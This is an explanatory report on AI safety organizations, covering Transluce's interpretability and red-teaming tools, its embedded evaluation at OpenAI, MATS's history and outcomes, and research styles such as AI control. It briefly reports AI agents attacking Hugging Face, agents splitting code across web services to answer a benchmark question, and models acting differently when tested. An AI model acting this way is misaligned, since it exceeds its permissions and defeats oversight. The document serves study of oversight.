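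Steinhardt and Schwettmann wanted their tools to be scalable, with AI doing most of the analysis, since nobody can read a training set the size of the internet. They also wanted the tools to be open, so that anyone could use them and point out mistakes. They planned to start with models that anyone can download, so that outsiders could check the results, and to work with AI companies and governments later. Their reasons explain why someone outside the companies should do this work, but not why it had to be done outside Berkeley and MIT.

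Both founders had already used AI models to explain data or other models. Steinhardt's group at Berkeley used one language model to generate possible differences between two collections of text and another to check them against more of the text. At MIT, Schwettmann worked on software that describes in plain English what parts of an image model respond to, and on an agent that runs its own experiments on such models. Transluce's first tool also uses one model to generate an explanation and another to test it.

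### Describing every neuron in a model

A neuron is one of the small units that make up a neural network. For each word or word fragment the network reads, the neuron produces a number called its activation. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, wrote descriptions for all 458,752 neurons of one type in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. The method has four steps:

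1. The software runs a large collection of chats and web pages through Llama and saves the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. A language model called the explainer reads 10 to 20 of these excerpts, with the most strongly activating words marked, and writes a description. It makes 25 attempts.
3. Another model, the simulator, reads a description and some new excerpts. It guesses the neuron's activation at each word on a scale from 0 to 10.
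4. The software compares the guesses with the real activations and keeps the description that produced the best guesses.

The score is the correlation between the guesses $s_t$ and the real activations $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)(a_t-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2 \, \sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and 0 means they have no linear relation to it. For one neuron, the explainer's descriptions included technical or official terms, which scored 0.01, and word fragments such as "ab," "stab" and "LAB," which scored 0.86. The first description scored badly because it was too vague for the simulator to predict which words would activate the neuron.

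The team then compared the software with a person. Four people tried the task, and the one with the best scores, one of the researchers, spent six hours describing 100 randomly chosen neurons and could revise each description after seeing its score. The software's descriptions averaged 0.61 and the person's 0.55, and the software did better on 75 of the 100 neurons.

The comparison favored the software because it had 25 attempts per neuron, while the person made about three. Choi and colleagues found that the best score rises steadily with more attempts. They had also trained the simulator on descriptions from a similar explainer, so the scores may have been biased toward that style. To check, they repeated the scoring with a larger Llama model that had no such training. The software kept a small lead, though the averages fell to 0.38 for the software and 0.34 for the person.

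The software is therefore probably about as good as a careful person at this task, and much cheaper. The whole database cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron, whereas a person would have needed almost 14 years of full-time work. A university group could have afforded the database, so computing costs don't explain why the founders set up a nonprofit.

But matching a person is a low standard here. A correlation of 0.61 means the guesses account for about 37% ($0.61^2$) of the variation in a neuron's activation. With the independent simulator, the figure is about 14%.

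### Can a model's explanation of another model be trusted?

A language model can write a plausible but wrong explanation of a neuron, and this was common in earlier work. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which introduced the method that Transluce refined, reported that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly and that even GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people.

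Transluce's main safeguard is to score each description by how well it predicts activations on text the explainer has not seen. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that a trained simulator might still give high scores to descriptions that mean little to a human reader. They also tested descriptions mostly on the excerpts that activated a neuron most strongly, so a description may be wrong about the neuron's weaker activity. Some neurons that seemed to respond to the Bible also activated on unrelated text.

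That last problem may come from the neurons themselves. *NeuronScope* (2026) points out that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a single description of one is vague and too general. Its method breaks the explanation into parts, groups them by meaning and revises each group's explanation against the neuron's real activations.

Even an accurate description of a neuron covers only what activates it, not how it affects the model's answer. Users can test that effect by switching neurons off in another of Transluce's first tools, an interface built on the descriptions. One early user asked Llama how many times the letter r appears in "berry," and it answered zero. The user found active neurons associated with Indian currency, perhaps because "Rs" is short for rupees, and switched them off. Llama then answered correctly. This is a single anecdote, but it is the right kind of evidence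 because the user tested the supposed cause by changing it.

### Searching for prompts that cause bad behavior

Neuron descriptions are most useful once someone has noticed a problem. To find problems, Transluce trained "investigator" models to write prompts meant to provoke a chosen behavior in a target model. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) lists authors affiliated with Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Transluce, including Percy Liang, Steinhardt's former advisor.

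It is easy to give a model a prompt and see how it responds, but hard to start with a response and find a prompt that would cause it. The researchers used the easy direction to teach the hard one:

1. They send the target many ordinary prompts and save its responses.
2. They train the investigator on these pairs in reverse, so that it learns to guess a prompt from a response.
3. The investigator writes several prompts for each response they want. They measure how likely each prompt makes that response, and train the investigator to prefer the better prompts.
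4. They repeat the third step, with a penalty for prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written.

Without the penalty, the investigator tends to settle on one trick, such as telling the target to repeat a sentence. In round $i$, a prompt $x$ for a desired response $y$ therefore earns

$$\log p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p^{(i-1)}(x \mid y).$$

The first term is high when the prompt makes the response likely. The second lowers the reward when the earlier investigators, $p^{(i-1)}$, would probably have written the same prompt, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

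Researchers often want to provoke a general behavior instead of an exact sentence. In that case, one model first guesses a response that would show that behavior, and the investigator then looks for a prompt that would produce that response.

Li and colleagues tested this on false beliefs, such as the idea that veins look blue because the blood in them lacks oxygen. They made 3,600 targets from the wrong answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The investigator wrote 25 candidate prompts for each target, and the best one got a small Llama model to support the false belief 85% of the time. Combining three rounds, with 75 prompts per belief, raised this to 93%. The first two steps reached 82% without the later training.

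The investigator was searching for prompts that caused false answers, so the 85% figure does not measure how often ordinary users would get them. The same Llama model also judged whether each response supported the belief, and one of the published examples is doubtful. For the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote as a character who had just been bitten, and Llama continued the story, which is not necessarily a factual mistake. Readers can spot doubtful examples like this themselves, because both the prompt and the response are in plain English.

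Later investigators write more realistic prompts. *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page from the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, describes how these investigators found models encouraging self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming messages. These findings are more useful to a developer than the vampire story because a real user might send such messages.

### Docent

In March 2025 Transluce released Docent, which searches transcripts of AI agents. A transcript records what an agent wrote, which tools it used and what they returned. Steinhardt noted in *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent* that a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or word fragments), and an evaluation may produce thousands of them.

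A user uploads the transcripts and describes a behavior in ordinary words. Docent turns the description into detailed rules for deciding whether a transcript shows the behavior. Schwettmann said in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk published by FAR.AI, that this step is necessary because even people disagree about what counts as, for example, sycophancy.

A language model then applies the rules to each transcript separately, and a further step groups the results. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives the example of an agent that tries to open files that don't exist. Docent describes each attempt and then sorts them by cause. The user can open the transcripts to check the results.

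*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that Docent helps users find broken test tasks and faults in the software that connects a model to its tools, either of which can make a capable model look weak. Docent also revealed unexpected behavior, such as GPT-4o writing nonsense about "chestnut facts" after failing repeatedly at one task. Transluce later used Docent to investigate why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents.

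Users can easily check the transcripts that Docent flags, but to tell what it missed, they would have to read a random sample of the rest, which is the kind of work Docent is supposed to save them.

### Rules for outside evaluators

Transluce also began setting rules for third-party evaluators, outside organizations that test AI companies' models. It founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard that lists minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. Evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest, and the company whose system they test must not control their organization or finances.

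Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has serious gaps. The checklist asks whether evaluators work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left the company a month earlier, or is discussing a job there, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

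One of Bak-Coleman's examples involves Transluce's report on AI models and mental health, which evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. A co-author had earlier consulted for OpenAI and is listed as a contributor to the company's safety report on that model. Readers would want to know this, although it doesn't show that Transluce's report was biased, and experience with a model's safety may be useful to an evaluator. The forum could easily extend the question to earlier work.

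In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) also objected that the forum's twelve members share funders and staff ties with one another and with the AI industry. An evaluator could follow every rule about its relationship with one company and still depend on the same small group of people as other evaluators.

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Evaluator Forum responded on September 18 with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which set out five conditions. More than 200 people have signed it, including Steinhardt, Schwettmann, Stuart Russell and FAR.AI's Adam Gleave.

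### Six weeks inside OpenAI

Two months later, Transluce accepted terms from OpenAI that fall short of several of those conditions. Under the agreement, which it published on November 13, its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks starting in early December. They will review the company's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in detail, which makes it possible to compare them with the letter:

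| The forum's letter | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and control what they write | Transluce accepts no payment and has editorial control, but OpenAI approves its staff and covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Several organizations take part | OpenAI chose four |
| Evaluators publish findings and evidence, with redactions only for specific reasons such as privacy and security | OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information"; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
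| Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board | Transluce can take concerns to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report |
| Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including secure funding | The published terms include no specific protection |
| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Transluce gets a handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on any further requests |

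OpenAI's right to approve staff is a reasonable way to screen people for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. But a company could also use that right to keep out someone it expected to be critical, so it matters whether Transluce can say publicly that OpenAI rejected a person and why.

The redaction terms are more worrying. Almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so the phrase could cover most of the evidence for a finding. Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo Research, another of the four assessors, described a clearer limit, which is that OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable (post quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Apollo also has more time. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of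 six working at OpenAI for four months.

Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. The forum had proposed minimum conditions two months earlier, but no company had to follow them.

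Mowshowitz welcomed the program because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but thought that the program as it stood broke Altman's promise. That seems fair. Transluce will see material that outside evaluators generally have not seen, including raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers).

### What the report could prove

Transluce's report could prove that one of OpenAI's tests is flawed. If Transluce's staff find even one transcript in which a model deceived someone but the test scored it as honest, they will have shown that the test can miss deception. OpenAI could then fix the test, and the board committee could ask how many decisions had relied on it.

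A report that found no problems would prove much less. Suppose a bad behavior occurs in a share $p$ of transcripts, and the evaluator's tools catch a share $c$ of the cases. The chance of finding none in $n$ randomly chosen transcripts is $(1-cp)^n$. This falls to 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{cn}.$$

With 10,000 transcripts and tools that catch half the cases, the evaluator could rule out only rates above about 0.06%, at the usual 95% confidence. If a company's agents did a million tasks a day, there could still be up to 600 cases daily. The calculation also assumes a random sample, and OpenAI controls what Transluce can see beyond the agreed material.

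The models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem and divides the company's methods into fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behavior. Transluce's pilot mainly concerns the fixed tests. Transluce could find them well designed without showing that OpenAI would notice a problem during training. Apollo and a third assessor, METR, will come closer to examining that.

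The biggest limitation for the public is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but if it finds a serious problem there, the finding could appear only in the board committee's version of the report, and the public version could still be reassuring. The committee can act on the private version, but outsiders could not check whether it should have acted.

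Transluce will publish what further access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. These details may be as informative as the findings, because they will help readers judge how far to trust a result that shows no problems.

The pilot follows the founders' 2024 plan of working with companies after testing their tools in public, but it is less open than they wanted. Transluce and OpenAI plan to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not yet settled the terms. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot stop companies from using future access to influence current evaluations, and Transluce will write its first report while hoping to be invited back.

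## From the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative to MATS

Unlike the other three spinouts, MATS grew out of a training program. The two Stanford professors behind the initiative it came from did not specialize in AI.

### SERI at Stanford

Stephen Luby, who studies infectious diseases, and Paul Edwards, a historian of technology, taught Stanford undergraduates a course called "Preventing Human Extinction." Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* explains that the initiative (SERI) grew out of their teaching, with them as co-directors. They and a group of students launched it on May 15, 2020, according to EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. SERI ran talks, a summer research program for undergraduates and several reading groups, one of which introduced students to AI safety.

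Open Philanthropy had earlier given Stanford $250,000 for the two professors' work with students. Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* lists a further $1.5 million over two years, awarded in January 2021. Both grants were for teaching students about global catastrophes in general.

SERI probably still operates, though the evidence is thin. In 2026 Luby Lab's web page *Existential Risks* described the lab in the present tense as a partner of SERI, but the page may be out of date. The risks it listed for SERI included nuclear war, pandemics, bioterrorism and extreme climate change, but not AI.

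### The trial in autumn 2021

MATS, then short for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, started as a six-week trial in the autumn of 2021. *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (Zhang, Hubinger and Warlop, 2021) announced the program that December. Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop organized it, and Evan Hubinger was the only mentor. Hubinger had no doctorate and had learned AI safety research at MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley.

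Each participant took an existing piece of alignment research, usually a post on the Alignment Forum, and wrote a clearer and longer version of it. Hubinger chose the posts and judged the results to decide who would go on to do original research with a mentor. The organizers expected 10 to 15 posts and invited readers to comment on them.

Ryan Kidd, who now runs MATS with Christian Smith, was one of about five people who reached the research stage. In a January 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he recalled that the trial had no open applications. The organizers took people nominated from an introductory course on AI safety.

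Kidd credits Warlop and Zhang with starting the program. Zhang soon left to co-found the Center for AI Safety with Dan Hendrycks and became its chief operating officer. Warlop left soon after Zhang, and Kidd has led MATS's strategy since about mid-2022. The program's organizers and name came from Stanford, but its first research agenda came from Hubinger.

### Why the program moved to Berkeley

The second cohort did its research in Berkeley in the summer of 2022. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022) gives the organizers' reasons. They thought many capable people stayed out of the field because they lacked contacts, colleagues or financial security. The organizers also liked the collaborations that resulted from giving the first cohort shared housing and offices. Berkeley had more people for newcomers to meet, and the program paid for networking events with alignment researchers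 in the Bay Area.

The organizers believed mentors' time was their scarcest resource and designed the program around it. Mentors wrote their own selection questions and could leave whenever they wanted. The organizers would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than give a mentor a weak one.

Scholars spent four weeks reading part-time, then two weeks on a trial project with a mentor. Those who did well moved to Berkeley for eight weeks of research. They received $22,000 in all, plus expenses.

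### The separation from Stanford

Open Philanthropy's grants show fairly closely when the separation happened. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program* lists the first three, totaling $195,000, which went to BERI, not Stanford. A year later the program also received money through AI Safety Support, another charity. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* records a smaller grant to Conjecture, a London AI company, to extend the third cohort there.

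| Cohort | Awarded | Recipient | Amount | Stanford named? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 2021 | BERI | $195,000 | Yes | Good Ventures |
| Second | April 2022 | BERI | $1,008,127 | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
| Third | November 2022 | BERI | $2,047,268 | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
| Third | November 2022 | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
| Third, in London | April 2023 | Conjecture | $245,000 | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
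| Fourth | June 2023 | BERI | $428,942 | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
| Fourth | June 2023 | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | Yes | Open Philanthropy |
| Not stated | After June 2023 | BERI | $2,641,368 | No | Open Philanthropy |

The last grant describes the program as a collaboration between BERI and AI Safety Support. Organizers were still advertising jobs at "SERI MATS" in June 2023, but the cohort that began that winter was called MATS, so the separation probably happened in the second half of 2023. By then Stanford's role may have been small, since outside charities had handled the money from the start. The third cohort received about $3.6 million through BERI and AI Safety Support, 18 times what the first had received a year earlier.

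BERI was the program's fiscal sponsor and employed or contracted its staff. According to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, this arrangement was in place before 2024, and MATS Research has since been an independent charity with a British subsidiary. Kidd says the program had outgrown its sponsor. Some funding still went through another organization for a time. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* lists $2,381,609 awarded to AI Safety Support in May 2024 for the sixth and seventh cohorts.

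Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, later made grants directly to MATS Research, including one of $2,321,550 for research during the winter of 2024–25. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* lists a grant of $23,648,000 over two years from May 2025, but the site marks that entry as having failed its source check.

MATS remains in Berkeley but has no formal tie to the university there either. MATS's *Autumn 2026* warns applicants not to expect student cards.

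### From application to next job

People who join MATS, whom it now calls fellows, go through six steps. The details of the first three come from the application process for the cohort that starts in January 2027, as MATS describes it:

1. *Application.* Applicants choose among seven tracks, which range from experiments on AI models to biosecurity. They write short essays, name two references and take a 20-minute reasoning test.
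2. *Central tests.* Applicants for the experimental track take one or two tests of research judgment and technical skill. The coding test lasts three to five hours.
3. *Selection by mentors.* Applicants who advance apply to particular mentors, who often add interviews or tasks of their own. Mentors rank the applicants, applicants rank the mentors, and MATS matches them using both lists.
4. *Training and research.* Fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Training now runs alongside the research, through workshops and seminars. Fellows usually write a research plan halfway through and present their results at the end.
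5. *Extension.* Fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months. Their mentor has to endorse them, and reviewers judge their work without knowing whose it is.
6. *Next job.* Fellows leave with a mentor's reference and often a paper. Those with Anthropic mentors often go to Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI.

Most fellows also have a research manager, a MATS employee who helps them plan and overcome obstacles. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* (2023) explains that the research manager should not be the one evaluating fellows, because fellows may have problems they would not take to their mentor.

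On average, fellows spend more time in the extension than in the main program. *Applying to MATS* reports that about 75% of fellows continue into the extension. If each of them stayed only the minimum six months, the average fellow would spend 3 months in the main program and $0.75 \times 6 = 4.5$ months in the extension, which is 60% of the total.

*My experience applying to MATS 6.0* reports that one applicant tracked 31 hours of work on the application, though most people probably spent less. The applicant found that mentors cared most about earlier research close to the mentors' own.

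### The latest cohorts

The summer 2026 cohort was the largest up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of selection data, reports about 2,200 applicants. About 600 reached the mentors, who made about 120 offers, so about 5.5% of applicants received one. In an earlier forum comment, Kidd had put the acceptance rate at about 15%.

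That was the first cohort for which MATS reviewed applications centrally instead of leaving the review to each mentor's group. MATS used a language model to screen the first applications and score the later materials. For the autumn cohort, MATS barred applicants from using language models to write their answers, except on tasks that allowed it.

The same analysis found that, in three cohorts, a standard coding test predicted which applicants were admitted but not how highly mentors later rated them. This is partly to be expected, because applicants with low scores were seldom admitted, so mentors rarely rated them. Other information in the applications did not predict the ratings strongly either, explaining between 8% and 34% of the variation, depending on the cohort.

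MATS fellows in summer 2026 received $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals, travel and $12,000 for computing (*Apply to MATS Summer 2026*). For January to April 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month, or about $19,200 in total, and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects (*MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*). The extension pays $7,680 a month. A Berkeley graduate researcher on a half-time appointment earns at most $4,480 a month and has to pay for housing.

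MATS began running three cohorts a year in 2026. It takes about 300 fellows a year, according to its job advertisement *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection*. Kidd said the median fellow was 27. About 15% already had a doctorate, and 20% had no bachelor's degree.

### What happens to alumni

MATS had 631 alumni when it advertised its winter 2027 cohort. It reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security and that 10% have co-founded active startups in the field. In January 2026, Kidd put the first figure at 80% of 446 fellows, counting independent researchers living on grants. MATS gives no response rate for either estimate, so the drop from 80% to 75% could reflect a change in who answered or how MATS counted.

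An older survey is easier to interpret. Richards reported that 46% of alumni from the first four cohorts, or 72 people, answered it in 2024. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control and another 29% were researching alignment independently, a total of 78%. The share of all alumni still in the field would be $0.78 \times 0.46$, or 36%, if everyone who did not answer had left, and 90% if they had all stayed. The true share is probably nearer 90%, because people who haven't left a field completely may still ignore a survey, but the survey alone is not enough to confirm this.

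MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, equal to about 28% of the 446 fellows Kidd counted a few months later. When asked how the program had helped them, 32 alumni named better research or technical skills, 30 named a stronger résumé, 24 named professional connections, and 21 named a reference from their mentor.

### Why the outcomes do not show what MATS caused

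Even a survey that everyone answered would leave out the counterfactual, meaning what fellows would have done without the program. Let $Y_1$ be 1 if a fellow works in AI safety after MATS and 0 otherwise, and let $Y_0$ be the same for that person had MATS turned them away. The effect of the program on its fellows is

$$E[Y_1 - Y_0] = E[Y_1] - E[Y_0].$$

MATS estimates the first term, $E[Y_1]$, at about 75%. The program added 15 percentage points if 60% of fellows would have ended up in the field anyway, and 55 if only 20% would have. MATS admits people who already want to work on AI safety and have often done research in it, so $E[Y_0]$ could be quite high.

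Kidd has argued that it is not. In his forum comment, he wrote that many rejected applicants were very good researchers or engineers who could find nothing better, and that the realistic alternative was to move to a research hub and hope a mentor answered their emails. He added that an independent analysis would be better than an internal one.

An evaluator could do such an analysis using the rejected applicants. For summer 2026, mentors put about 63 people on a waiting list, ranked just below the 120 who received offers. Since applications predict performance poorly, people just above and below the cutoff were probably similar, and the evaluator could compare their jobs two years later. With 60 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 17 percentage points, so one cohort would give only a rough answer. Combining several cohorts would reduce that margin, but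 the comparison would still be imperfect because some people on the waiting list will have got in later or joined other programs.

A second difficulty would remain, because a fellow may have taken a job that someone else would have filled. The 2025 answers about résumés and references make this plausible, since a credential can decide who gets a job without adding to the number of researchers. Kidd replies that safety organizations have money for more staff but cannot find people who meet their standards. If so, most of the jobs would otherwise have stayed empty for a while. His evidence is what hiring managers told MATS. They know their vacancies well but have little reason to doubt their own standards.

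### Does MATS supply the AI companies?

MATS draws mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some fellows go on to work at these companies. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kidd and has donated to MATS, said the fiercest criticism of AI safety research is that it always ends up making AI more capable. MATS is open to the same criticism because it trains people for the companies' safety teams.

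In the 2024 survey, one of 72 alumni (1.4%) said they worked directly on capabilities. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three, including two who answered after the main results were compiled. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities. The third worked on startups meant to improve AI safety.

Kidd accepted much of the wider criticism. He told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work." His example was training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Researchers developed this method to make models follow human wishes, but it also made them far more useful. He thought someone else would soon have invented it. He also thought commercial pressure to build advanced AI was too strong to stop, so safety researchers should make safe methods cheap enough for companies to adopt. He called the race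 between companies reckless and said governments would have to slow it down.

The reply depends on the claim that the pressure cannot be stopped. Someone who thinks the government could halt the largest training runs, as Hendrycks now proposes, has more reason to worry about where MATS sends people. Kidd's own account also weakens the case for joining a company, because he said fellows regularly do excellent interpretability research on models that anyone can download.

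### Do mentors decide what fellows study?

In the 2022 announcement, the organizers were "generally more excited" about scholars working on a mentor's agenda than on their own for the first few months. Some of the autumn 2026 mentors still assign a project's direction and let the fellow decide only how to carry it out. Others, including a biosecurity mentor, give fellows wide latitude to choose.

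Fellows have only about 12 weeks, so it makes sense for them to start from a mentor's question, as many doctoral students do with their advisors. MATS compares choosing mentors to applying to PhD supervisors. MATS makes the more important choice earlier, when it selects the mentors. *MATS mentor selection* reports that for winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors together asked for 223 scholars, when MATS expected to take 80.

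MATS asks a committee of 20 to 40 researchers, strategists and heads of organizations to rate the candidates. When readers of *MATS mentor selection* objected that the committee members were anonymous, MATS answered that it had expected anonymity to make them more honest, and then published some of their names. The names help readers look for conflicts of interest, but the committee still consists of established people in the field, who may favor research like their own.

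In MATS's defense, Kidd says it supports many agendas at once because nobody knows which will work. He acknowledged that the committee might be biased and said MATS adds some mentors for variety. In early 2026, tests of AI models made up 27% of the program, interpretability 26%, methods for supervising and controlling AI 18%, research on how AI agents behave and interact 12%, governance 10% and security 9%. The mix had changed since *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* set out a plan to reduce the dominance of interpretability.

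Alumni have also started their own research agendas. Kidd named the founders of Timaeus and Simplex, which both study the theory of how neural networks learn, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. But he would not advise most fellows to do the same. He thinks people who are good at developing existing ideas should keep doing that, because the field's main research directions are still its most promising.

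## How far academic training explains the research style

Dan Hendrycks, Adam Gleave and Jacob Steinhardt all trained in machine learning research groups, and their organizations work much as those groups do. They pick tasks that can be scored, compare new methods with simple baselines, run experiments on existing AI models and write papers for conferences. One explanation is that the founders brought this style from their doctorates.

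If academic training explains the research style, founders with different training should work differently, and organizations without roots in a university group should be less likely to share the style. The explanation would be weaker if the founders already worked this way before their doctorates.

### Theory at the Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is the best evidence that academic training matters. Its founder, Paul Christiano, has a Berkeley doctorate in theoretical computer science, a field in which researchers mostly prove what algorithms can and cannot do. When ARC advertised for researchers in early 2022, it had two on staff and wanted people who could design algorithms, prove theorems or formalize concepts. It was looking for methods that would keep working however large AI models became and however they worked internally, which experiments on current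 models could not confirm.

ARC's report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* illustrates this research style. A researcher proposes a way to train an AI system, then looks for a case in which it would fail. In the main example, an AI system guards a diamond, and a burglar tampers with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The system may have internal information that the diamond is gone. If its developers train it to answer questions by rewarding answers that people judge correct, it might learn to answer truthfully, or to say what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers whenever people can check, so the training rewards them equally. This counterexample is enough to reject the method without running an experiment.

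But Christiano had also co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," which promoted experiments, and ARC, though devoted to theory, soon had a team testing language models. By March 2023 the team had evaluated GPT-4 and Claude. According to METR's *Updates*, it became a separate nonprofit, METR, that December. In 2025 METR found that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months. It also ran a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools.

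### Experiments at Redwood Research

Redwood Research is based in Berkeley but did not come from a university group, and it has run experiments for years. In May 2022 it studied whether training against attacks could make a language model highly reliable, using a writing task in which the model had to avoid describing injuries. Six months later it published an explanation of how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to."

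Redwood Research then developed "AI control," methods for supervising an AI system that should work even if the system tries to get around them. It presented this work at ICML, another major machine learning conference. So an organization can adopt the academic style, including publishing conference papers, without growing out of a professor's group. It could learn the style by reading papers, hiring researchers or working with other organizations.

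A university group can also produce more than one style. Gleave's experiments and the mathematical off-switch game both came from CHAI. Different kinds of experimental training, meanwhile, seem to lead to similar work. Transluce's other founder, Sarah Schwettmann, trained in brain science at MIT and used to study biological neural networks, according to MATS's *Sarah Schwettmann*. Yet in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* she too put measurement first, proposing AI agents that estimate how close other systems are to failing in real use.

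### What the organizations have published recently

For a rough comparison, the table sorts the 20 newest entries in the publication lists of the Center for AI Safety (*AI Safety Research*), FAR.AI (*All Publications*) and, as a reference point, METR (*研究*, "Research").

| | Center for AI Safety | FAR.AI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and datasets | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Other experiments, methods and test reports | 7 | 13 | 17 |
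| Software tools | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Conceptual work and policy texts | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Period covered | March 2024–September 2026 | June 2025–February 2026 | June 2025–November 2026 |

None of the lists gives the conference or journal where a paper appeared, so the table cannot separate conference papers from preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. The sorting is based on titles and short summaries, and moving one entry to another category changes an organization's share by five percentage points. The lists are also incomplete. FAR.AI's *News* includes research from June and September 2026 that is missing from its publication list, and METR keeps most of its policy work, such as testimony to the US Senate, on another page.

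Even so, the organizations differ more clearly in what they study than in how much they experiment. Nearly half of the Center for AI Safety's entries are benchmarks, Hendrycks's specialty as a doctoral student. FAR.AI labels eight of its 20 entries "robustness," which was Gleave's doctoral specialty. These two organizations have academic founders but do not stand out for doing experiments. METR, which grew out of a theory group, has the fewest conceptual and policy entries.

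FAR.AI has pursued the same interest in its interpretability research. In 2024 it tested three published explanations of how neural networks perform particular tasks, including Redwood's explanation of GPT-2 small. According to *All Publications*, Redwood's and one other failed to match the full model even on ordinary inputs. A founder's doctorate seems to predict what the organization will look for better than it predicts whether the organization will run experiments.

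Transluce is harder to compare. Its research page had 29 entries in early November 2026, including 11 on training AI models to oversee other models, 10 evaluations and five investigations of incidents. Four of the six newest entries covered what AI agents had done on the public internet, and three of those were blog posts by volunteers. One post described unidentified agents that used public web services to analyze a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner, apparently to answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam. One agent had split its code across 42 web addresses.

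This work is more like an accident investigation than a benchmark paper, because nobody designed the task or its score in advance. METR did similar work in August, when it helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Transluce is the only one of these organizations led by a working professor, but its latest work is among the least like a conventional conference paper.

### "Research as a Stochastic Decision Process"

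Doctoral students also have to learn which ideas to try and when to give them up. Steinhardt (2018) tried to turn this judgment into a method in *Research as a stochastic decision process*. A stochastic decision process is a series of choices with partly random results. Steinhardt had made little progress for over a year before adopting the method, and afterward finished a project every four months on average, though other changes also helped.

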